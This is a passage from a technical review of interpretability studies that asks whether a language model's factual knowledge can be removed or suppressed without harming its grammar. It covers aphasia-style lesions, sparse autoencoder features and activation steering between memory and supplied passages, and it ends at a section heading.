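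At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms also differed. MLP damage shifted outputs toward unclear meaning, stock phrases and wandering off the topic, while attention damage led to relatively more faults of fluency and phonology (the sound structure of words). Roll and colleagues measured the size of this difference as a distance:

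d = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the rates of symptom i after the two kinds of damage. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. It rose to 8.05 points when lesions wiped out a whole matrix. The difference is reliable, since it recurred across model families and prompts, but it is small. Spread evenly over 21 symptoms, 3.73 points would be about 0.8 points each.

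Vague, off-topic writing is roughly what we would expect from a model that had lost its facts but kept its grammar, as in semantic dementia. But MLP damage also harmed fluency. Damage to one of the three MLP matrices often reduced the output to punctuation or a repeated function word, such as "the". The battery also does not test factual recall, so the vagueness might come from lost knowledge, losing track of the prompt, or general damage.

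Larger models are also harder to damage. At 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The contrast between MLP and attention damage returned only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Zeroing 25% of one kind of MLP matrix then caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with about 2% for one kind of attention matrix.

Two other studies tried to reproduce particular types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out function words and word endings, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If a model had separate parts for form and content, damaging the form part should produce output like Broca's aphasia, and damaging the content part should produce output like Wernicke's.

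*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) compared two related models. OLMo has an ordinary MLP in each layer, while OLMoE, a "mixture of experts", has 64 smaller MLPs per layer and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia, recorded which parts contributed most to that training, and then damaged up to 2% of those parts in the original models. These lesions lowered scores on a clinical language test more than random lesions of the same size did. In OLMo, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia led to similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than the Broca lesions.

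Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the mixture of experts separates the two types better. But two lesions can lower an overall score at different rates while damaging the same abilities. Roll and colleagues make a related criticism of work that matches models to types of aphasia. They compared the outputs of lesioned models with 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. Some lesions produced text that resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but the detailed symptoms, and how often they occurred together, were still very different from those of patients.

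The October study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), casts further doubt on separate types of impairment. It describes a search through the attention heads of 11 models for sets whose removal made the model sound like a patient with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia while telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, as judged by a classifier trained on real transcripts. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set. On new prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The lesions still damaged language in general, lowering the median score on 15 short questions from 8.5 to 4. The result agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in OLMo, but it doesn't test their claim about OLMoE, because none of the 11 models is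 a mixture of experts.

Of the three studies, only the October one included a standard test of factual knowledge. Its damaged models answered questions on global facts and world history from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The log-probability of the correct letter fell by a median of 0.89, so its probability fell to about 41% of its original value. The drop was larger in the Llama-2 chat models (1.59) and much smaller in the Pythia models (0.11), which probably could have answered few of the questions before the damage.

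These results don't show that the lesions erased facts. The models had to read a series of solved examples and then answer with a single letter, so damage to their ability to read the examples would also lower the score. The score also falls whenever a damaged model shifts probability away from the letters A to D. Comparing the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" after a simple prompt would be a fairer test because it requires much less language ability.

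### What a double dissociation would require

If a lesion ruins a model's grammar but hardly affects its answers about capitals, grammar and facts might depend on different parts, or the grammar test might simply be more sensitive to any kind of damage. Neuropsychologists rule out the second explanation by looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs only one ability and another lesion impairs only the other. Here, one lesion would have to reduce closed-book accuracy to chance without changing scores on minimal pairs. A different lesion in the same model would have to lower minimal-pair scores while leaving the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" intact.

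*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports a partial double dissociation between Chinese and English, tested by separately ablating the neurons that favour each language in 17 models. The test adds how much more ablating the Chinese-favouring neurons harms Chinese than English to how much more ablating the English-favouring neurons harms English than Chinese. This sum was reliably above zero in every model, but one large difference can make it positive. A full double dissociation requires both differences, and only the Chinese one held up in all 17 models.

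None of the ablation studies shows a double dissociation between facts and grammar. Han and colleagues come closest. They read what their damaged models wrote and found that lesions to language neurons caused errors of syntax and word form but largely preserved the reasoning, while lesions to physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Together with the accuracy figures, this is good evidence of a double dissociation between grammar and reasoning about the physical world. The experiment could easily be repeated with factual questions, such as capitals and birth dates, in place of the physical tasks, but it might not give the same result.

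A double dissociation would not prove that a model has separate modules either. Roll and colleagues note that Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that partial damage to a small neural network can produce a double dissociation without separate modules. This matters less to someone who wants to remove knowledge than to a neuroscientist. A lesion that removed the facts and spared the grammar would be useful whether or not the opposite lesion existed, and however the model was organised.

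It may be hard to remove knowledge while sparing fluent language by switching off individual neurons or units. Switching off a neuron that contributes to both a fact and a grammatical rule affects both. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the structure they were looking for may not correspond to individual units, and that other ways of dividing up a model's activations might reveal it.

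## Sparse features for facts and for grammar

A language model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gemma-2 2B, which has about 230,000 MLP neurons and learned from roughly 2 trillion tokens of text. According to the superposition hypothesis, such a model represents each concept as a direction across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. The best-known example comes from an image model, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is the wrong unit to study.

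Concepts can be spread across neurons even when there are enough neurons to give each concept its own. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, imagine a network whose hidden states have only three numbers. It could represent "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). It could also represent them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). If the network only multiplies and adds, suitable weights make both versions behave identically. An engineer could remove "animal" from the first version by setting the third number to zero, but doing so in the second would damage all three concepts.

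### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find the directions a model uses. It takes in a hidden state h, turns it into a longer list of numbers z, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The matrices W_e and W_d and the vectors b_e and b_d hold the weights that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. In one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B, h has 2,304 numbers and z has 16,384, but typically only a few dozen features are active at once. Training minimises

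‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds λ to the loss for every active feature. Without it, the autoencoder could copy h into the first 2,304 entries of z and learn nothing. Some autoencoders have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the k strongest features.

When feature i is active, the decoder adds z_i · v_i to the reconstruction ĥ, where v_i is the feature's direction. To ablate the feature, researchers replace h with h − z_i · v_i while the model runs. The features never reconstruct h perfectly, and this subtraction leaves the error, h − ĥ, unchanged.

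Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that the encoder determines which states activate a feature, while the decoder determines what the feature adds. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but those texts don't show its effect on the model, which ablation measures.

### Features for facts

Chen and colleagues compared features with knowledge neurons, the small groups of MLP neurons that earlier work had linked to single facts. They used Gemma-2 2B and 9B, for which other researchers had trained autoencoders at every layer. The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Flanders is [Brussels]". For each fact, they ablated every feature that was at least 30% as active as the strongest one. They then measured the percentage drop in the right answer's probability, so a fall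 from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as 75%.

| What they ablated | Loss in Gemma-2 2B | Loss in Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the hidden state after the MLP | 85% | 84% |
| Features of the MLP's neurons | 73% | 78% |
| Features of the hidden state after attention | 42% | 55% |
| Knowledge neurons | 45% | 43% |

Ablating only the most active feature after the MLP reduced the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron did.

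Some of this advantage may come from the procedure. Chen and colleagues replaced the original activation with a reconstruction built from the remaining features, instead of subtracting the ablated features from it. This also discarded the reconstruction error, whereas ablating neurons left the rest of the activation unchanged. They also chose features by how active the features were, so the selection could include features the model needs to predict any noun. Ablating those would make "Brussels" less likely without removing anything specific to Flanders.

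A separate test measured how selectively the features activate. The researchers took the features that were active on five kinds of fact: offices held, record labels, official languages, employers and locations. They ran the model on sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share of these five kinds from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The features were barely active at 0% and became steadily more active as the share rose. Neurons chosen in the same way were already active at 0%, and their average activity changed little. Features therefore distinguish between kinds of fact better than neurons do. But every input was a statement of fact, so the test can't show whether the features stay inactive when a model only has to choose between "is" and "are".

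Chen and colleagues developed FeatureErase to delete private data permanently by editing the model's weights. For each feature linked to an unwanted fact, it uses the autoencoder to identify the MLP neurons the feature draws on. It selects those where the feature's weight exceeds 0.1 and sets the matching weights in the MLP's output matrix to zero.

They tested it on 1,500 invented facts, such as the social security number of a person called Alice, using six differently worded questions for each fact. The models first learned these facts through extra training. Chen and colleagues give the approximate scores below for the two models together.

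| After the edit | FeatureErase | Neuron-based editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 80% | 65% |
| Fails when the question is reworded | 70% | 25% |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 70% | 20% |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Neuron-based editing mostly blocked one wording of the question, which at best suppresses the fact. FeatureErase did much better, but about three in ten reworded questions still produced the private fact. About three in ten unrelated questions also got wrong answers. Unless the models already got many of those wrong before the edit, this is a lot of damage for an edit aimed at invented personal details.

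The last two rows are the only measures of general ability, and neither isolates grammar. The invented facts may also be unusually easy to erase. A model that has just learned Alice's number from a few sentences may store it in fewer places than the capital of France, which appeared in many contexts throughout training.

### Features for number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that represent a grammatical category, such as plural or past tense, in many languages. They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3 8B and of Aya-23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each category and language, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category from the model's hidden states. They then used gradients, much as Hanna and colleagues did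 for circuits, to estimate how strongly each feature influenced each probe, and kept the top 32 features.

Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers ablated every feature shared by at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%.

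This shows that a few features carry most of the information the probes use. It doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it writes, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on the probes. A second experiment tested the model's own output. Llama-3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers set a single feature for tense, number or gender to an unusual value. Changing one feature was often enough to change the translation, for example from present to past tense, but for some categories it wasn't.

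The changes were also selective. According to the probes, altering the tense rarely altered the number or gender. However, the researchers often had to push a feature beyond its natural range, which sometimes made the translation break down. Some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on the translations. The researchers checked for side effects only on other grammatical categories, not on facts.

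Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number through an entire model. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards but writes grammatical English. They gave it prompts such as "The men in the park" and measured its preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs. A single verb pair would have been misleading, because a feature that favours "has" over "have" may have as much to do with tense as with number.

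The model selects the verb in three steps. First, the word "men" activates features that mark it as plural, some of which are present in the token's initial vector, before any layer has processed it. Singular nouns mostly have no matching feature, so singular appears to be the default. Second, attention copies the plural information to the last word of the prompt, either directly or through the word just after the noun. Third, the copied information suppresses a feature that favours singular verbs and, less importantly, activates features that favour plural ones.

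The researchers then swapped the values of single features between matching singular and plural sentences. In Gemma-2 2B, giving one feature in a plural sentence its value from the singular sentence moved the choice of verb 47% to 110% of the way to the singular sentence's, depending on the type of sentence. The opposite swap moved it only 25% to 37% of the way. In Llama-3.1 8B, swapping one feature moved the choice 33% to 88% of the way from plural to singular and 67% to 96% of the way from singular to plural. Verb agreement in these larger models therefore depends heavily on a single direction. An engineer trying to remove facts could identify that direction in advance and protect it.

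Knowledge may be harder to separate from grammar in Pythia, because its plural features are sorted by meaning. One is strongest on words for people, such as "women", "children" and "farmers". Another is strongest on objects such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion. Someone trying to remove knowledge about people might delete the first feature and make the model worse at matching verbs to "women". Gemma and Llama have fewer plural features, and one dominates in each, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

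### Testing facts and grammar in one model

None of these studies ablated factual features and tested grammar, or ablated grammatical features and tested facts, so none could show a double dissociation between factual knowledge and grammar.

The experiment looks feasible in Gemma-2 2B, where Chen and colleagues found features for facts and Solinsky and Pakhomov found a dominant plural feature. One test would ablate the features for "The capital of Flanders is Brussels" and check whether the model still chooses "are" after "The men in the park". The other would ablate the plural feature and check whether the model still prefers "Brussels" to "Rome" after "The capital of Flanders is". A control run should pass the hidden states through the autoencoder without ablating anything, to measure the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

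*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) provides indirect evidence from features that respond to a single word. Ablating a feature for a function word, such as "the", lowered that word's logit by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.07 for a proper noun. The drop exceeded 0.1 for 38% of the function-word features and 13% of the proper-noun features. If this pattern holds more widely, individual features matter more for grammatical words than for names. Removing a name would then require finding many features, and deleting even one wrong feature could harm grammar. But the study measured only each feature's effect on its own word, so it doesn't show whether deleting names would make the model worse at predicting function words.

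### When a feature is not needed

Cho and colleagues tested whether a model needs a feature that reliably fires on a word by running ablations at 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. In 178 of them, ablating single-word features lowered the logits of their own words significantly more than ablating comparable features did. So these features usually contribute to the model's output.

Whether the contribution is essential depends on the autoencoder. The researchers also measured how highly the ablated state ranked the word at the same layer. With the LlamaScope autoencoders, tested on two 8-billion-parameter models, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features, which suggests that other features compensated for the missing one. With the Gemma Scope autoencoders on Gemma-2, the figure was 62% to 71%. These results come from different models, but the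 effects of features for the same words also differed between two kinds of autoencoder applied to the same Gemma models. An engineer may therefore delete a feature that looks essential with one autoencoder and find that the model hardly needed it.

Forcing a feature on can also make it seem to have a role that it doesn't normally have. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia that strongly promotes plural verbs when forced on. In normal use, however, it tracks the noun inside a relative clause and plays no part in agreement with the main subject.

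A feature can also fail to fire on something it supposedly represents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature's direction can match a concept exactly even if the encoder never activates the feature when the concept is present. Ablating the feature then has no effect. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a related failure called absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for capital cities might not fire on Paris because Paris has its own feature, so deleting the general feature would not change how the model processes Paris. A larger autoencoder may also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features to delete depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

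To remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France, an edit must remove the link from France to Paris, and even a perfect feature for either place alone does not isolate that link. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that a Paris feature may matter whether a prompt asks for the capital of France, discusses European cities or compares tourist destinations. Ablating it might stop the model from naming the capital of France, but it could also stop the model from understanding a supplied passage about Paris, in which case closed-book and open-book accuracy would both fall.

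Finally, some of what a model represents may not appear in the features. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders explained 80% to 90% of the variance in nearly all the states they examined, and a fact could remain in the unexplained part. High explained variance doesn't guarantee meaningful features either, since autoencoders trained on an untrained copy of Pythia explained about as much. Their autoencoders also didn't help explain how attention chooses which word to copy from. When features in an important attention head were ablated one at a time, 11.04% of them more than halved the flow of plural information, compared with 11.62% of random directions.

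### Whether neurons are as mixed as they seemed

Several studies from 2026 question the reason for using autoencoders. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata attributes that model's mixed neurons to design problems and weak tools for studying it. After later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

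Cammarata estimates, as a working hypothesis, that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports this with measurements of how few neurons a model needs at a time. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, keeping just the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts for each token raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

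That measurement came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss in each. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, a prediction involves more of them in a larger model.

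Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports the finding that bears most directly on removing facts. It examines both what makes each neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B is active for a prompt about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two unrelated topics, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

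This weakens the argument that an engineer must untangle neurons before changing them. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. But a neuron with one clear function still doesn't correspond to a single fact. Deleting the "John" neuron could weaken the model's answers about the Gospel and the software, and perhaps about everyone else called John.

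Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. An engineer could therefore identify which concepts contribute to an answer, and might predict what else a deletion would damage. Deleting one fact without harming others would still require disrupting a particular combination of neurons while keeping each neuron usable for other purposes.

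## Steering a model away from its memory

Researchers have found directions in a model's hidden state that affect whether it answers from memory or from a supplied passage, and others that affect whether it recalls or reasons. Steering along these directions leaves the facts in the weights. No known study has switched off all of a model's world knowledge by changing a single "answer from memory" direction. If such a direction existed, using it would be much easier than deleting facts one feature at a time, which would be slow.

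### Adding a direction and removing one

Activation steering uses two operations. The first adds a multiple of a vector v to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the state the opposite way. The second operation, directional ablation, removes whatever the state contains along v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

To find v, researchers usually run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, then subtract one set's average hidden state from the other's. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), the earliest version of this method, from 2023, used a single pair of prompts, and later work averaged over many.

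In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of this kind to study memory. One prompt is just a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the other puts a false statement before it, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in several wordings without the statement, but answered with the false alternative after reading it. Their v is the average state at the last token of the plain questions minus the average for the misleading prompts. Adding v therefore pushes the model toward "Paris", and subtracting it pushes toward "Lyon".

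A vector found this way captures every consistent difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Here the misleading prompts are longer and always contain a passage. Lou and colleagues therefore also tried passages that were irrelevant or that agreed with the model. The conflicting passages gave the most effective vectors, so v reflects more than the presence of a passage. But in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), adding an irrelevant difference in topic between the sets made ordinary steering 46% less effective. An engineer who contrasted factual questions with small talk to find a "world knowledge" direction would get a vector that also reflected proper names and question marks.

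### When removing knowledge changes grammar

Suppose that hidden states have only three numbers, that the current state is h = (3, 1, 2), and that v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) carries some knowledge. The component of h along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Removing it gives

h′ = (3, 1, 2) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2)

Suppose the second coordinate encodes grammatical number, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular. The engineer meant to remove knowledge but has changed this coordinate from 1 to −1.08, so the model will now write "the keys is".

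The size of this side effect depends on the angle between the two directions. If g is another direction of length 1, ablating v changes the component along g from h·g to

h·g − (h·v)(v·g)

The factor v·g is the cosine of the angle between v and g, which is 0.8 in the example. If v were (0.995, 0.1, 0), v·g would be 0.1, and the second coordinate would fall only from 1 to 0.69, which still indicates plural. If v and g were perpendicular, the second coordinate would not change. Suppression therefore avoids damaging language only when the knowledge direction is nearly perpendicular to every direction the model needs for language.

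In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a measurement. They define the side effect on a feature f as f·(h′ − h), and average its square over the features that steering should not change. When they steered a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a higher average closely predicted lower accuracy, with a correlation below −0.9 across six benchmarks.

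Large models have room for many directions that barely interfere with one another. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2 2B's hidden states, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model's features form clusters instead of pointing in random directions, so a push toward one cluster disturbs many features together. Knowledge and grammar probably overlap in Pythia's plural features, which Solinsky and Pakhomov found sorted by meaning into groups such as people and objects.

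An engineer who knows the direction for grammatical number could protect it by first subtracting from v the part that lies along that direction. In the example, v becomes (0.6, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) after rescaling to length 1. Ablating this new vector gives (0, 1, 2), and the plural survives. But this state still has a component of 0.8 along the original v, so some of the unwanted knowledge survives too. Where the directions overlap, the engineer has to give up some grammar or leave some knowledge in place. Fluent writing also depends on much more than grammatical number, and each further direction would need the same protection.

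### Choosing between a passage and memory

The best-studied direction of this kind controls whether a model answers from a passage or from its memory when the two conflict. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

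They first trained Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 such examples. Then they took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied attention outputs from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. At layer 16, they searched for a single direction u such that swapping only the component along u would also switch it. Finally, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set that component by hand:

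h′ = h − (h·u)u + cu

This removes the old component and adds a fixed one. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory.

When Minder and colleagues set this one number by hand, the trained model scored 83%, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction worked in the ordinary Instruct model, which had not been trained on the task. That model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% when given only the question and the statement, but did well once the prompt included ten solved examples. Minder and colleagues also found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

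A single axis treats more reliance on memory as less reliance on the passage, although a model may draw on both. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) therefore extends the method to two dimensions, which separate the contribution of memory from that of the passage.

Lou and colleagues tested their simpler vector, the difference between two averages, on NQ-Swap. Each question in this set comes with a passage that contains a substituted answer. The table shows the share of responses that named the desired answer and not the competing one.

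| Model | Remembered answer, before and after steering toward memory | Passage's answer, before and after steering toward the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

The right-hand column is more relevant here because steering toward the passage is closer to silencing memory. Steering had an effect, but in 44.5% of cases Llama still failed to give only the passage's answer, instead giving the remembered answer, both answers or neither. The same vector also helped with other tasks, making the four models better at using retrieved documents, long conversation histories and written rules.

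In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) used sparse-autoencoder features to steer the same choice between the passage and memory. They looked for the features whose activity best predicted which source a model would use. In Gemma-2 9B, these were fewer than 0.05% of the features in the layers they edited. At the last token of the prompt, they subtracted the features for the unwanted source and added those for the wanted one. On NQ-Swap, steering toward the passage raised accuracy from 42.7% to 77.7% in Llama-3 8B and from 46.0% to 73.8% in Gemma. Steering toward memory raised it from 26.6% to 47.5% in Llama-3 and from 26.3% to 44.1% in Gemma. With an ordinary steering vector, Llama-3 reached only 51.9% for the passage and 37.9% for memory.

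In the later comparison by Lou and colleagues, sparse features had no clear advantage over a well-chosen single direction. Steering toward memory on NQ-Swap with sparse features reached 58.7% in Llama-3.1 and 77.3% in Gemma, while steering with the single direction reached 56.8% and 80.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the features for the unwanted source without adding anything, which is the closest these experiments come to removing the use of memory. Accuracy dropped to zero for both the remembered answer and the passage's answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they successfully removed the features behind the original behaviour. But if the subtraction had only stopped the model from using memory, the model should still have given the passage's answer, so the subtraction must have damaged something that both sources need. The scoring required an exact match with the expected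 answer, so the zero could mean gibberish or well-formed wrong answers.

In their main results, Minder, Zhao and their colleagues evaluate only the answers and do not measure fluency. Most of these answers are a few words long, so a model could get them right and still write poor paragraphs.

### Recall and reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5 + 2) ∗ 3?", with questions that call for memory, such as what the capital of the USA is. The researchers used six sets of questions, including maths problems, plain factual questions, and the MMLU-Pro exam, which they divided with the help of GPT-4o ratings. They subtracted the average hidden state for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions to get a direction.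 The more reasoning an exam question needed according to GPT-4o, the further its hidden state extended along this direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama-3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

The researchers then steered four base models toward memory on the memory questions and toward reasoning on the reasoning questions. Gemma-2 9B improved from 37.5% to 50.1% on the exam's memory questions and from 29.2% to 44.7% on its reasoning questions. Llama-3 8B improved from 41.1% to 48.3% on the memory questions and from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning questions. Accuracy on the memory questions fell as the researchers steered the models toward reasoning.

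That is suppression, but probably not of world knowledge in general. Steering toward memory raised scores by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points on PopQA, a set of plain factual questions and the purest test of recall among the six. The direction may reflect how a model approaches an exam question more than its access to facts. The two kinds of question also differ in more than their need for memory, for example in how many numbers they contain, although the direction separated them across several subjects and languages.

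Llama-3 first answered 10 Gbps when asked how fast a 4G network transmits data. After the researchers steered it toward memory, it gave the expected answer, 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps, which must already have been available from its weights. They steered it the same way on 184 questions that it had answered incorrectly while its hidden state lay on the unexpected side of the divide, and 21% of the answers became correct. But all 184 answers were wrong to begin with, so even a random disturbance could only have increased the number of correct answers.

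World knowledge can also interfere with logic. Models tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, as in this example: "All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. Therefore, all edible fruits are fruits." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built about 16,000 arguments that varied in validity and believability. They subtracted the model's average internal state behind wrong judgements from the average behind correct ones, and steered the model along the difference.

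They measured the influence of content by averaging two gaps in accuracy, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal believability. They also measured perplexity on ordinary web text, so this is one of the few studies of steering and knowledge to measure how much steering degrades language modelling.

| Model | Accuracy on arguments | Influence of content | Perplexity on English text |
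|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 | 24.29 → 24.77 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 | 18.95 → 20.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 | 14.59 → 15.17 |

English perplexity rose by 2.0% in Llama, 8.6% in Gemma and 4.0% in Qwen. Gemma's perplexity on Chinese text rose by 12.3%. Valentino and colleagues call these side effects minimal, which is fair for a method meant to improve logic. But the intervention was modest and only reduced the influence of believability on the models' answers in one kind of task. Suppressing all world knowledge would presumably need a much larger intervention. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish between worse grammar and worse prediction of facts.

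Gemma also got worse at other kinds of reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.2% on a synthetic test of deduction from stated premises, and from 92.0% to 85.6% on a test of noticing when a logically valid inference conflicts with the facts. Neglecting its knowledge could explain the second drop, but the larger drop in deduction makes general damage a more likely explanation. In two models with 3 billion parameters, no fixed value of α helped, and the researchers had to let the steering vary with the prompt.

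### The facts stay in the weights

All these methods change whether and how a model uses its memory, but none changes what the memory contains. This is easiest to see when the steering is reversed. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, a model with c set to 6 follows a passage that says London is the capital of France and answers "London", while the same weights with c set to −6 produce "Paris".

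Results from Lou and colleagues show that a model can retain much more knowledge than it shows in its unsteered answers. On the hardest questions in NQ-Swap, Llama gave the remembered answer only 12.4% of the time, but adding one steering vector raised this to 49.8%. With the strongest evidence they tested for the false answer, Llama gave the remembered answer 17.1% of the time without steering and 47.9% with it.

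Even the weaker claim, that steering suppresses facts, goes beyond what these experiments tested. Minder, Zhao, Lou and their colleagues only steered the model on prompts that contained a passage or other text it could use. A model that prefers "Lyon" after reading that Lyon is the capital of France may still answer "Paris" when the prompt has no such text. To test suppression, the researchers would have to apply the steering that favors the passage to prompts without one, and check whether closed-book accuracy falls.

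Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, came closer to reducing a model's reliance on memory in general. They collected cases in which Llama-3 8B Instruct's answer from memory contradicted an accurate passage, and found that a group of middle-to-late MLP layers had more active neurons in these cases than in others. They then multiplied the activations in those layers by a number λ between 0, where the layers contribute nothing, and 1, where the model is unchanged. Lowering the activations made the mistaken answers from memory less probable.

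This is blunter than steering along one direction, because it scales down everything those layers contribute. Every circuit Hanna and colleagues found, for grammar as well as facts, included every MLP layer, so this probably does some harm to language. The full method also trains the model, partly by penalising it unless the passage makes the correct answer sufficiently more probable. Faithfulness to the passage rose by an average of 6.17% on one benchmark and 54.63% on another, but because of the training, it is unclear how much the suppression achieved by itself.

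### Why one direction cannot erase millions of facts

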